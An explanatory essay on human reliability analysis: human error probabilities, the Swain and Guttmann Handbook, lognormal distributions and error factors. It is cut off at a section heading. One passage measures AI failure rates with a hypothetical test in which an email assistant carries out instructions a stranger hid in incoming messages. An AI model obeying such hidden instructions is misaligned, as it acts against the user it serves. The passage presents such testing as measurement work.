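# Lognormal distributions and error factors for human error probabilities, and what they suggest for AI failure rates

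## Human error probabilities and the ranges put around them

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the practice of identifying the errors people could make in a technical system and estimating how probable each one is. It developed in weapons work and nuclear power, where engineers already had failure probabilities for pumps and valves and wanted comparable numbers for the people who operate them. Analysts assign each error a human error probability (HEP). Nobody knows this number exactly, so they put a range around it. They usually assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, and state its width as an error factor, commonly between 3 and 10. People who test AI systems have a similar problem when they count a system's failures and have to estimate how far the true failure rate could be from the observed one.

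### Errors divided by opportunities

An HEP is the chance that a person makes a given error on one opportunity to make it. Where records exist, it is a simple fraction:

HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

Swain and Guttmann (1980) consider counts of this kind the most useful information an HRA can have. Their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, hereafter the Handbook, is the standard reference in the field. In one experiment they rely on, British naval petty officers read power meters aloud from 30 inches away, about the distance at which control room operators read meters. The officers made 60 errors in 2,520 readings, an HEP of .024, or one error in 42 readings.

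The numerator depends on what counts as an error. The naval experimenters accepted a reading if the last digit was off by one. In another experiment, where any wrong digit counted, the HEP was .05. The denominator is often harder to get. American nuclear plants report certain events to the regulator. These reports mention many human errors, but only ones that nobody caught in time. Nobody records how often operators made the same errors and corrected them.

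An HEP in the Handbook is the probability of making an error, whether or not someone corrects it. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a driver who has a .01 chance of trying to insert the car key upside down. If the driver starts the car three times a day, this will happen about once a month. The HEP is .01 even though the driver notices the error every time.

The tabulated value, or nominal HEP, applies to ordinary conditions. According to Bell and Swain's *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (1983), this means that the plant is running normally, the operators are qualified and have at least six months in the job, nobody has to wear protective clothing, and the light and noise in the control room are tolerable. When conditions differ, the analyst adjusts the number for performance shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower the chance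 of error, such as stress, training or a badly labelled control. For example, the Handbook gives a .0005 chance of turning a control the wrong way when it moves as people expect, .05 when it moves against a strong habit (an American light switch that is off when up, for instance), and .5 when the operator is also under high stress.

### One accident sequence

HEPs feed into probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines equipment failures and human errors to estimate how often accidents occur. The first full-scope PRA of nuclear plants was the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. It used event trees, diagrams that start from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and fork at each safety system according to whether the system works or fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. If the events along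 a path are independent, its probability is the product of their probabilities. To find the probability that a given system fails, the study used a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the smaller faults that could cause it.

Human error enters the study mostly through its fault trees. NRC's *Failure Data* (1975), published with the study, gives the example of a valve that is closed when it should be open. The valve may have failed mechanically, staff may have closed it for a test, or an operator may have forgotten to reopen it after the last test. In some of the study's fault trees, causes other than hardware contributed far more to system failure than hardware did.

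In this example, every number except the human error probability is invented. Suppose that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of reactor operation and that emergency cooling water must then pass through one valve. The valve has a .001 chance of being jammed shut. Operators also close it for 45 minutes each month to test it, which adds another .001 chance that it is closed when the pipe breaks. They may also forget to reopen it after the test, and Swain and Guttmann put the chance of omitting a step in a procedure at .003. Any one of these causes is enough to block the water, so the combined probability is very nearly the sum of their probabilities, .005. Multiplying by the frequency of the pipe break gives one loss of cooling in two million reactor-years. The forgotten step accounts for three fifths of that.

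Suppose a second person checks the valve against a written list. The Handbook's nominal probability that a checker misses an error in routine monitoring is .10, so the human contribution falls from .003 to .0003 and the total falls to .0023. Analysts call such a check a recovery factor.

Multiplying error probabilities is risky when one person performs several tasks. Suppose the plant has a second cooling line with its own valve, so that cooling fails only if both valves are shut. If the two lapses were independent, their joint probability would be .003 × .003, or nine in a million. But if the same operator has to reopen both valves on the same round, forgetting one makes forgetting the other much more likely. Under what Swain and Guttmann class as high dependence, the probability of forgetting the second valve after forgetting the first rises to about .5, and the joint probability to .0015.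 They say that neglecting dependence is the most common mistake in analyses of this kind.

### Reading one entry

The Handbook's entry for reading a number off an analog meter is ".003 (.001 to .01)". The central value comes from the naval experiment's .024. Plant operators seldom need the last digit of a reading, and a related experiment had shown errors falling more than tenfold when the permitted deviation doubled from one tenth to two tenths of a scale division. A tenfold reduction gives .0024. Swain and Guttmann chose .003, the value already used in the Reactor Safety Study, to allow for people who read meters from farther away. Most of their HEPs were likewise extrapolated from a related task or based on the judgement of people who knew the work.

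The entry means three misreadings per thousand, with a lower bound of one per thousand (.001) and an upper bound of ten per thousand (.01). These bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles. The analyst thinks there is about a 5% chance that the HEP is below .001, a 5% chance that it is above .01, and a 90% chance that it is somewhere between.

Swain and Guttmann call .003 their "best estimate" but do not say, where they define the term, whether they mean the median, the value with half the distribution on either side. In a lognormal distribution, the median is the same multiple of the 5th percentile as the 95th percentile is of the median. This multiple is the error factor. The spacing of the entry is consistent with .003 being a lognormal median, since .003 is 3 times .001 and .01 is about 3.3 times .003.

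The mean is the ordinary average, and in a range shaped like this it is higher than the median. If five crews have HEPs of .001, .002, .003, .005 and .01, the median is .003. If every crew reads a thousand meters, they can expect to make 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 errors, or 21 in 5,000, so the mean is .0042. The worst crew's high HEP raises the mean but doesn't affect the median. Someone who wants to know how many errors to expect across all the crews needs the mean.

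### Differences between crews, and ignorance about them

A range around an HEP can represent two different things. One is variability, meaning real differences in error probability between people, crews, plants or situations. Suppose a plant has four crews whose chances of misreading a meter are .001, .002, .004 and .009. An analyst who knows all four figures from years of complete records, but not which crew is on duty, still has to give a range of .001 to .009 for that crew. More records would not narrow this range, although retraining the fourth crew might.

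Suppose a second analyst has no records and thinks the average crew's HEP, which is actually .004, could be anywhere from .001 to .01. That spread is state-of-knowledge uncertainty, the analyst's ignorance of the true value, and evidence reduces it. If the analyst watches each crew take 5,000 readings and counts 80 errors in the 20,000 total, the estimate of the average becomes .004, with a 90% range of roughly .0033 to .0047, but the crews' HEPs still differ from one another as much as before.

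In the Handbook, Swain and Guttmann give a single range for each probability to cover both variation in people and conditions and uncertainty in their own assessment. Bell and Swain add that the bounds rest on judgement and are not statistical confidence limits, which one could calculate from a count of errors.

### From weapons work to reactors

Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, date the first HRA to the 1950s, when Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, studied human error in aircraft weapon systems. Alan Swain, who co-wrote the Handbook, worked there. For many years reliability analysts in the weapons field gave nearly every human action the same HEP, .01, though they knew this was often too pessimistic. A first bank of human error data, the AIR Data Store, appeared in 1962, and by 1967 analysts had a technique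 that accounted for dependence between tasks.

Reactor engineers had meanwhile been trying to put probabilities on accidents. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, describes a 1953 proposal by General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford, the site of the government's plutonium reactors. He wanted to treat a disaster as a series of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimate the probability of each and combine them. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic numbers. Fault trees, borrowed from missile and aerospace work, made the idea more practical in the 1960s.

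In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the Reactor Safety Study under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A draft came out in 1974 and the final report in October 1975, after about 70 person-years of work. Swain and his Sandia colleague Henry Guttmann did the human reliability analysis. The report only summarized their work, and readers had trouble seeing where particular HEPs came from, so Swain and Guttmann set out to explain the method and supply more numbers. They had been working on this for two years by September 1978, when Swain described the project in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978).

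An advance copy of the Handbook circulated in March 1980. The public draft that followed in October had several different uncertainty bounds but almost the same nominal HEPs. NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* dates the final version to October 1983. The Handbook's method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small steps, looks up a nominal HEP for each possible error, adjusts it for performance shaping factors and dependence, and calculates the chance that the whole job fails. Analysts often leave credit for recovery until last, because a sequence that is already improbable without it needs no further work.

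Later methods simplified THERP or tried to fix its weaknesses. According to the timeline in Kelly and Boring, HEART came in 1986 and ASEP, a shortened THERP, in 1987. ATHEANA, from 1996, belongs to a group of methods that focus more on how operators understand a situation. The 1980 draft had a gap here, giving no HEP for errors of judgement because there were too few cases to estimate one. SPAR-H, published in 2005, uses worksheets on which the analyst decides whether a task is diagnosis or action, rates the performance shaping factors, calculates an adjusted HEP and corrects it for dependence. The result may not fall below a set minimum. NRC staff have since developed a general methodology called IDHEAS-G and searched the research literature for human error data to support it.

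### Failure rates from AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a test in which people give an AI system prepared tasks and score what it does. Each attempt is a trial. The AI failure rate is the share of trials, of a stated kind, in which the system does what it should not or fails to do what it should:

AI failure rate = failed trials ÷ all trials

Suppose testers want to know how often an assistant with access to a person's email obeys an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an incoming message. They write 100 such messages and run the assistant on each one five times, because it can behave differently each time it gets the same input. A person or a second AI model then reads the record of each run and marks whether the assistant carried out the hidden instruction. If it did so in 12 of the 500 runs, the failure rate is .024, the same as the petty officers' rate with their meters.

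The failure rate depends on the marking rule, as the naval figure depended on how the last digit was treated. If, in three more runs, the assistant drafted the reply the stranger wanted but never sent it, counting those runs as failures would make the rate 15 in 500, or .03. A stated rate must therefore come with the marking rule, the model version, the tools the model could use and the set of messages, just as the naval figure comes with a distance of 30 inches and an allowance of one digit.

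## The lognormal distribution and the reasons for choosing it

A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Every tenfold rise in a human error probability adds 2.3 to its natural logarithm, which is −6.9 for .001, −4.6 for .01 and −2.3 for .1. Plotted on the ordinary scale, the distribution has a hump close to zero and a long tail towards the high probabilities.

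A normal distribution needs two numbers: its mean (μ) and its standard deviation (σ), which measures how wide the bell is. A lognormal uses the same two numbers, measured on the logarithm. The height of the curve at an HEP of p is

f(p) = exp[−(ln p − μ)² ÷ (2σ²)] ÷ [p × σ × √(2π)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the formula for a bell curve in ln p, with an extra p in the denominator. The extra p is there because the step from .001 to .002 is much longer on the logarithmic scale than the step from .101 to .102, so more of the bell falls within it.

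### From the bell curve to the error factor

In any normal distribution, half the probability lies below μ and 5% lies above μ + 1.645σ. The logarithm of the HEP therefore has a median of μ and a 95th percentile of μ + 1.645σ. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

median = exp(μ)

95th percentile = median × exp(1.645σ)

5th percentile = median ÷ exp(1.645σ)

The error factor is the 95th percentile divided by the median, which is exp(1.645σ). Solving for σ gives

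σ = ln(EF) ÷ 1.645

An analyst who has only the bounds can calculate the median as the square root of their product, and the EF as the square root of the ratio of the upper bound to the lower.

The mean takes one more step. To average the HEP, one multiplies each value exp(x) by the height of the bell at x and adds up the results. Multiplying the bell by exp(x) moves its centre from μ to μ + σ² and scales it by exp(μ + σ²/2). The moved bell still has an area of 1, so the scaling factor is the mean:

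mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = median × exp(σ²/2)

The peak of the curve, the most probable value or mode, lies at the median divided by exp(σ²). Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide from NASA, list the same formulas. For four error factors they give:

| EF | σ | Mean ÷ median | Mode ÷ median | Percentile at which the mean lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
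| 3 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 0.64 | 63rd |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 69th |
| 10 | 1.40 | 2.66 | 0.14 | 76th |
| 30 | 2.07 | 8.5 | 0.014 | 85th |

The ratio of mean to median rises slowly at first and then fast, because it depends on the square of σ. With an EF of 30, the mean is 8.5 times the median, and the analyst thinks there is an 85% chance that the true HEP is below the mean. Above an EF of about 220, the mean is higher than the 95th percentile.

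### One HEP worked through

If the Handbook's .003 for misreading an analog meter is treated as a median with an EF of 3, the logarithm of the median is −5.81 and σ is 0.67. The 5th percentile is .003 ÷ 3, or .001, and the 95th is .003 × 3, or .009. The mean is .003 × 1.25, or .00375, and the most probable value is .0019.

We can also calculate the chance that the HEP is above any chosen level, such as .01. The logarithm of .01 is −4.61, which is 1.20, or 1.8 standard deviations, above the centre of the bell. About 3.6% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so that is the chance that the HEP is above .01. With the same median and an EF of 10, the chance is 19%, the bounds become .0003 and .03, the mean rises to .008, and the most probable value falls to .0004. A crew that reads 1,000 meters should then expect 8 misreadings instead of 3.75.

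The Handbook gives an upper bound of .01 for this entry, not .009. Two numbers determine a lognormal, so it may not match all three that the Handbook prints. A lognormal fitted to the bounds of .001 and .01 has a median of .0032, an EF of 3.2 and a mean of .0040, so the discrepancy is small.

The difference is larger where Swain and Guttmann deliberately made the bounds lopsided. For improperly mating a connector they give .01 (.005 to .05), because they thought the HEP could be further above .01 than below it. A lognormal with these bounds has a median of .016. The nominal .01 is at about the 26th percentile, though it is almost exactly the most probable value. An analyst who keeps .01 as the median and uses an EF of 5 gets a mean of .016, while one who keeps the printed bounds gets .020.

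Britton and colleagues show how much can depend on which central value an analyst holds fixed. In their example, a contractor's report gives a component's failure rate as 50 per million hours without saying whether this is a mean, a median or a mode. With an error factor of 9, treating 50 as the mean gives a median of 20 and a 95th percentile of 184. Treating it as the median gives a mean of 122 and a 95th percentile of 450. Treating it as the mode gives a mean of 727 and a 95th percentile of 2,680. They also compare a proven design with a redundant one whose parts are less reliable, and find that the safer choice depends on which central value is held fixed.

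They recommend treating the given number as the median. If an analyst fixes the mean and widens the range, most of the curve moves to lower failure rates, so knowing less about a component makes it look more reliable. In their example, raising the error factor from 3 to 9 with the mean held at 50 lowers the median from 40 to 20.

### Two end points and orders of magnitude

The Reactor Safety Study used lognormal distributions for pumps, valves and people. NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes how the study's analysts arrived at them. The study needed risk estimates accurate only to about a factor of ten, for a population of 100 reactors, so the analysts gave each failure rate a range instead of looking for the best single estimate from records that matched a component's manufacturer, specifications and operating conditions. They plotted figures from military,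 NASA, industrial and nuclear sources, which generally agreed to within one or two powers of ten, and chose a range that covered about 90% of the points. They rounded each end of the range to the nearest half power of ten, which is why so many of the study's numbers begin with a 1 or a 3.

The lognormal was convenient for this because it has two parameters, so once the analysts had treated the ends of a range as the 5th and 95th percentiles, only one lognormal fitted. But two end points also determine a unique normal, gamma or Weibull distribution (the last two, like the lognormal, are common choices for quantities that cannot be negative), so this convenience is not evidence that failure rates follow a lognormal.

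The spread of the data is better evidence, at least against the normal distribution. To fit a range from .0001 to .01, a normal distribution would need a mean of about .005 and a standard deviation of .003, which would put nearly 5% of it below zero, an impossible value for a probability. Because the sources differ by powers of ten, it is also natural to work with exponents and to treat .001 as the middle of the range, since it is ten times the bottom and a tenth of the top. This supports a logarithmic scale, but not a bell curve in particular. A distribution that gave equal weight to every exponent between −4 and −2 would be consistent with the same data, and the range covers only 90% of the points, so it gives little information about the tails, where the other 10% lie.

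NRC refers readers to the study's Appendix II, on fault trees, for its discussion of the lognormal. In Appendix III it compares the lognormal with failure rates for pumps, valves, electric clutches and diesels. None of these comparisons concerns human error.

Britton and colleagues give two more general reasons for choosing the lognormal, also for hardware. It takes no negative values, and its heavy right tail allows for failure rates much worse than the central estimate. They cite 1995 research at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory that compared several distributions and found the lognormal appropriate for simple components that can fail in only one way. The gamma and Weibull distributions take no negative values either. The lognormal also has no upper limit, so it can give values above one, which are impossible for a probability.

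### Skilled people and response times

Swain and Guttmann suppose that the logarithms of HEPs in nuclear plants often follow a normal distribution, because the performance of skilled people "tends to bunch up towards the low HEPs". Most trained operators seldom make a given error, and a few make it more often. In their earlier work on weapon systems, they had assumed that the HEPs themselves were roughly normally distributed. They think a nearly normal distribution is more likely in laboratory experiments, where researchers deliberately make a task hard so that people make enough errors to count.

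This is a good argument for a curve with its peak near zero and its tail on the right, but many curves have that shape. Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that Weibull, gamma and exponential distributions may also fit human performance closely. They also observe that managers tend to retrain, reassign or dismiss people who perform far below their group's average, which is a reason to doubt a long tail, since these are the people who would be in it.

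Bunching can also arise by chance. If 50 operators all have the same HEP of .01 and each does the task 100 times, about 18 will make no errors, 18 or 19 will make one, 9 will make two and 4 will make three or more. A chart of their observed error rates would bunch near zero and trail off to the right, though the operators do not differ. A lognormal could not include the observed rates of zero for the 18 operators who made no errors, since zero has no logarithm.

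The Handbook cites three sets of data in support of the lognormal. In 1967 Swain analysed records of human performance and found lognormal shapes for simple tasks, but only slightly skewed shapes, closer to the normal, for more complicated ones. In 1969 a British study by Green measured how long people in a nuclear plant took to respond to a simulated alarm during their normal work, and reported a lognormal distribution. Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at the Risø laboratory got similar, unpublished results in Danish research reactors. The Handbook also mentions an experiment by Mills and Hatfield (1974), who timed people on several realistic tasks and found that Weibull curves described the times best.

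Green's and Rasmussen's data are response times, not HEPs. The two are connected if an operator has to act within a time limit, because the HEP is then the share of responses that come too late. For example, if an operator's response times are lognormal with a median of 10 seconds and an EF of 3, and the limit is 60 seconds, the HEP is .0036. A whole distribution of response times therefore gives one HEP, and getting a distribution of HEPs requires knowing how operators differ. If a faster operator has a median of 8 seconds and a slower one 12.5, both with an EF of 3, their HEPs are .0013 and .0094.

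These three HEPs are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. This is not clear support for the lognormal, because a similar spacing would appear if each operator's times followed a normal distribution and the medians differed by equal steps. The time limit is far out in the tail, so small differences in speed become large ratios in the chance of being late. That would be a reason, independent of the shape that Green found, to expect a right-skewed distribution of HEPs.

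Swain and Guttmann call the parameters of their own curve speculative. One practical reason they give for using a lognormal is that an analyst may want the same distribution for human errors as for equipment failures. They also argue that the choice of distribution seldom changes the result much.

### Factors that multiply

The most general argument for the lognormal treats an HEP as a product. If an HEP is a base rate multiplied by factors for training, labelling, workload and so on, its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the base rate and the factors. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, almost regardless of how each one is distributed. An HEP that is the product of many independent factors is therefore approximately lognormal.

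Suppose, for example, that a task has an HEP of .001 in the best plants, and that poor training, poor labels and a heavy workload each double it. If each condition is present in half the plants, independently of the others, one plant in eight has an HEP of .001, three have .002, three have .004 and one has .008. On a logarithmic scale these values are evenly spaced and their distribution is symmetrical, with most of the plants in the middle. On an ordinary scale the distribution has a longer tail on the right, and its mean of .0034 is above the logarithmic midpoint of .0028, the square root of .002 × .004.

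Braband and Schäbe (2015), in *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition*, make a related argument for risk analysis in general. They looked for a family of distributions in which the product of two quantities from the family also belongs to it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and two well-known families then qualify, the normal and the gamma, but the gamma only if all quantities share one scale parameter, which would be too restrictive. They add that safety standards already grade hazard rates in bands a factor of ten wide, and that on such a scale it is natural to assume normally distributed errors. When they simulated the product of two normally distributed quantities, the result was slightly skewed, and a lognormal matched it closely but not exactly.

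This property is useful in PRA, where analysts multiply probabilities along a path. To multiply two independent lognormals, they multiply the medians and add the squares of the σ values. Suppose an operator's error has a median of .003 and an EF of 3, and the chance of a checker missing it has a median of .10 and also an EF of 3. The product has a median of .0003, a σ of 0.94 and an EF of 4.7. However, fault trees also add probabilities, and a sum of lognormals is not lognormal.

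The argument explains human error only if the factors multiply, are roughly independent, and are numerous enough, with none outweighing the rest. In THERP the factors multiply because Swain and Guttmann chose to model them that way. They multiply or divide the nominal HEP and both its bounds by the same number, which leaves the error factor unchanged.

The number of factors is usually small. Analysts seldom adjust an HEP for more than a handful of conditions in an HRA, though there may also be unnamed ones. The *Fault Tree Handbook*, a 1981 manual for engineers, gives more than 50 observations as an example of a sample large enough for the central limit theorem to be a close approximation. Some conditions are also far stronger than others. If one plant in ten had a control that moves against a strong habit, which raises the Handbook's HEP a hundredfold, the HEPs across plants would form two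 clumps, and a single bell curve would not describe them even on a logarithmic scale.

### An experiment on the shape

Direct measurements of how HEPs are distributed are rare. Heslinga (1988), in *Technique for Human-Error-Sequence Identification and Signification*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, set out to test the lognormal assumption. He knew of only one earlier study with extended measurements, by Klemmer and Lockhead in 1962, and thought its distributions looked lognormal. Real control rooms were unsuitable because errors there are so rare that he expected to need decades of observation, and because it is hard to find out how many opportunities for error each operator had.

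He built a laboratory task that resembled a control room procedure. A participant read a four-letter code from a screen and tried to remember it while reading out four other pairs of letters as interference. Next the participant picked out the original code from a list, used it to find one of nine meters in a grid, and typed the meter's number. Finally the meter appeared for a fraction of a second, and the participant pressed one of two buttons to report whether its pointer was within the marked limits.

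Heslinga varied the difficulty by using letters that did or did not sound alike and by giving participants more or less time. The grid stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds or 1 second, and the meter for 0.3 or 0.1 seconds. Participants then had 0.7 seconds to respond. Each person did 200 trials that counted, half at each time setting, in a session of about three hours. Fifty participants were students and 18 were power station operators, some still in training.

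For each person, he divided errors by opportunities to get an HEP for each type of error. Recognition, search and reading errors, plus late responses in the search and reading tasks, gave ten combinations of error and condition. For students and operators separately, he compared the spread of HEPs across people with a lognormal curve using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of people below each HEP and the share the curve predicts. The test did not reject the lognormal in any of the 20 comparisons.

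It did not reject the normal distribution either, which fitted the operators' data better than the lognormal for some types of error. Heslinga advised against switching to the normal on this evidence, because the operators' results varied too much. He concluded only that the data do not refute the lognormal.

The samples were so small that the test could hardly have settled the matter. At the usual 5% level, it rejects a curve only when the gap reaches about .31 for the 18 operators or .19 for the 50 students. The largest gaps were .22 and .14. These thresholds assume that the curve's median and width were not estimated from the data. If Heslinga fitted each curve to the same scores he was testing, as is common, the correct thresholds are about .20 and .125. Three of the 20 gaps would then be too large, two for operators and one for students, compared with about one expected by chance alone.

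Most of the spread in error rates came from real differences between people rather than chance. Students failed to recognise 4.1% of the codes in the easier condition. With about 100 opportunities each, students of identical ability would have had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points by chance, but the observed figure was 4.8. People who made more errors on codes that sounded alike also tended to make more on codes that did not, with a correlation of .83 among the operators and .85 among the students.

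For a lognormal, σ² = ln[1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)²], so these spreads correspond to error factors (EFs) of about 1.9 to 4.6 across the 20 comparisons. These EFs describe only how people differed on one artificial task, and they include some chance variation.

The experiment's HEPs were also larger than those typical of plant work. The group averages ran from .04 to .45, while the Handbook gives .003 for misreading a meter. Heslinga had made the task hard so that errors would be frequent, and Swain and Guttmann expect a curve closer to the normal under such conditions. His failure to reject the normal is therefore weak evidence about experienced operators doing routine work. The operators in the experiment did significantly worse than the students in seven of the ten comparisons, perhaps because students used keyboards more often and because operators learn to think before they act.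 Heslinga says it is unknown whether the experiment is valid for control rooms.

### Differences between people and an analyst's ignorance

The human data in this section (Green's alarm responses, Rasmussen's follow-up, and Heslinga's students and operators) all describe variability in performance, from person to person or from one occasion to the next. Such data can justify a distribution for the HEP of whoever happens to be on shift, provided the analyst knows how the plant's operators differ.

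The Handbook's ranges also cover uncertainty in the nominal HEP, so Swain and Guttmann made them wider than the variability they expect among plant personnel. For variability alone they suggest a σ of 0.42, which assumes a 4:1 ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles and corresponds to an EF of 2. If variability and the other sources of uncertainty are independent and combine by multiplication, the squares of their σ values add up. Differences between people then make up 40% of the total when the EF is 3, 19% when it is 5 and 9% when it is 10. So even proof that operators' HEPs are exactly lognormal would apply to less than a tenth of the total when the EF is 10. If people differed by the widest spread in Heslinga's data, an EF of 4.6, it would still apply to less than half of that total.

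The remainder includes differences between plants and the analyst's ignorance of the true nominal value. The *Fault Tree Handbook* allows an input distribution to represent either plant-to-plant variation or the analyst's belief before seeing new data (a Bayesian prior). NRC treats its distributions as describing a population of 100 plants, but says they can also be read as Bayesian priors. The calculation is the same under both interpretations, but they need different supporting evidence. Data on how skilled operators differ from one another don't show how far Swain and Guttmann may have been wrong when they scaled a naval experiment's .024 down to .003.

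A better argument for using a lognormal here is that an analyst's estimate is likely to be wrong by some ratio, and doubts about ratios are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. If the right reduction of the naval figure was fivefold or twentyfold instead of tenfold, Swain and Guttmann's estimate is off by a factor of two in one direction or the other. Britton and colleagues make a similar point about experts in general, citing research that people perceive quantities logarithmically. Like the scattered data in the Reactor Safety Study, this argument supports a logarithmic scale but not specifically a bell curve. Testing for a bell curve would require a set of past HEP estimates and the error rates later observed for the same tasks. If the logarithms of the ratios between them formed a bell curve, that would be direct evidence for using a lognormal to describe analysts' uncertainty.

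## How the factors 3, 5 and 10 were set

Nobody in the 1970s had a collection of past HEP estimates to compare with the error rates that followed, so analysts set the widths of their ranges in other ways. The Reactor Safety Study looked at how much published failure figures differed. Swain and Guttmann started with measured differences between workers and widened the ranges by judgement.

### Widths from scattered data

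The study's hardware ranges were generally one or two powers of ten wide, because its sources disagreed by about that much. The EF is the square root of the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound, so a range of one power of ten has an EF of √10, or about 3.2, and a range of two powers of ten has an EF of 10.

Diesel generators, which supply a plant's emergency systems when the grid fails, have one range of each kind. NRC puts the chance that a diesel fails to start on demand between .01 and .1, an EF of 3.2 around a median of about .03. It puts the rate at which a running diesel fails under emergency loads between .0003 and .03 per hour, an EF of 10 around a median of .003. Industrial sources gave .0001 to .001 per hour for that failure, so the top of NRC's range is 30 times their highest figure. The ranges therefore reflect judgement as well as data. The analysts set each one over several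 rounds, using their experience of reliability work and plant operation to decide how much weight each source deserved.

Both ends of each range were rounded to half powers of ten, so a range one to two powers of ten wide could only have an EF of 3.2, 5.6 or 10. These are close to the 3, 5 and 10 of later HRA, but this may be a coincidence, since Swain and Guttmann explain their factors differently.

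NRC reports that the study's results hardly changed if a range covered 85% or 95% of the distribution instead of 90%. The change is noticeable for a single failure rate, but small for a study meant to be accurate to about a factor of ten. With an EF of 10, the mean is 2.7 times the median if the end points enclose 90% of the distribution, 3.6 times if they enclose 85%, and 2.0 times if they enclose 95%.

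The ranges are wide partly because the records were poor. The analysts checked their ranges against 303 safety-related failures at 17 American plants in 1972, and NRC says that better nuclear data could have made the ranges narrower. They had even less data on pipe ruptures. No plant had suffered a catastrophic failure of its main cooling loop in about 150 reactor-years, and the other sources were rough and left "much freedom of interpretation". The analysts gave these ruptures an EF of 10.

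### Human errors in the same study

NRC says that there were too few data on human errors to determine either the shape or the spread of their distribution. The study's HEPs came partly from the British and Danish atomic energy authorities and from Imperial Chemical Industries, but most of those figures were estimates by technical staff. The rest came from weapons production, maintenance and testing, and the analysts had to decide how closely that work resembled work in a reactor. A few numbers transferred directly. For example, British experience was that operators left large hand-operated valves in the wrong position about once in 100 times after non-routine work, if only the valve itself showed its position, and the study used .01 unchanged.

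Two specialists independently estimated each HEP to the nearest power of ten, and NRC reports that they agreed every time. They attached error factors to cover possible variations and uncertainties in the final estimates. They never estimated an HEP below .00001, because experience had made specialists sceptical of lower figures for anything but the simplest acts.

The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scale was so coarse. If one of them always had an unrounded estimate twice the other's, they would still round to the same power of ten about 70% of the time. Rounding also adds uncertainty, since someone who writes .01 may have meant anything from about .003 to .03. If the unrounded estimates are spread evenly over that interval on a logarithmic scale, the rounding error has a standard deviation of 0.66, almost the same as the σ of a lognormal with an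 EF of 3. So even perfect estimates would have needed an EF of about 3 after rounding.

In one case, the width came from reasoning about how two errors were connected. An operator had to close two test valves, with a .01 chance of forgetting each one. The chance of forgetting both would be .0001 if the lapses were independent and .01 if forgetting one always meant forgetting the other. The analysts judged the lapses to be loosely connected and took the lognormal median between these bounds, .001. If the bounds are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the EF is 10.

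### Typists, lamp makers and weapons assemblers

Swain and Guttmann started with a measure of how much people differ. The psychologist David Wechsler had compared workers in many jobs by what he called the total range ratio, which is the best score divided by the worst in a group with similar training, excluding the highest and lowest 0.1%. He found ratios of about 3:1 to 5:1 across human abilities in general. In factory and office work they were seldom above 3:1 and often near 2:1. He thought workers' unwritten agreements about output probably held these ratios down.

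The Handbook reprints his figures for nine jobs. Six are below, each with an EF calculated from its mean and standard deviation, assuming output is lognormal.

| Job | Workers | Mean output | Standard deviation | Range ratio | EF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounting lamp filaments | 100 | 104.9 per hour | 13.5 | 1.73 | 1.2 |
| Running an automatic lathe | 120 | 71.8 per day | 6.85 | 2.04 | 1.2 |
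| Punching cards | 113 | 232.2 per hour | 29.0 | 2.10 | 1.2 |
| Typing | 616 | 53.4 words per minute | 9.57 | 2.03 | 1.3 |
| Machine sewing | 101 | 72.4 per hour | 14.3 | 2.55 | 1.4 |
| Checking, posting and listing | 34 | 102.1% of average | 20.7 | 2.30 | 1.4 |

These EFs are far below 3, but they describe speed. Wechsler warned that range ratios based on errors were likely to mislead. To see whether the ratio held for errors too, L. W. Rook of Sandia analysed six months of production defects from a large plant that made electronic and electromechanical components. He reasoned that managers who care mainly about output get rid of slow workers, while managers in the nuclear weapons industry get rid of careless ones, so workers' defect rates there should also differ by less than 3:1. His unpublished 1962 study found ratios of about 2:1 for several types of defect.

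Rook's factory data are weak evidence about reactors, because the mechanism he proposed depends on managers being able to see who makes the errors. Inspectors can count an assembly worker's defects, but power plant operators often correct their own errors before anyone records them. In Heslinga's experiment, the spread between people had an EF of 1.9 to 4.6, which suggests that people can differ more in their error rates than Rook's data imply, although the task was artificial.

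In their weapons work, Swain and his colleagues had assumed a normal distribution and placed the ends of a 3:1 range three standard deviations from the mean, at 0.5 and 1.5 times the mean. For a mean HEP of .01, the range was .005 to .015. The 5th and 95th percentiles of that distribution are about .0073 and .0127, which corresponds to an EF of only 1.3.

The Handbook's estimate for reactors was more cautious. The σ of 0.42 that it suggests for differences between plant personnel comes from a 4:1 ratio, which is within the limits that Wechsler found. But the Handbook applies this ratio between the 5th and 95th percentiles, while Wechsler left out only the top and bottom 0.1%. Measured his way, a lognormal with a σ of 0.42 has a range ratio of about 13.5:1. A range ratio of 5:1, the highest he usually found, would give a σ of 0.26 and an EF of 1.5. So the Handbook's EF of 2 for variability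 was already wider than the data behind it.

### From 2 to 3, 5 and 10

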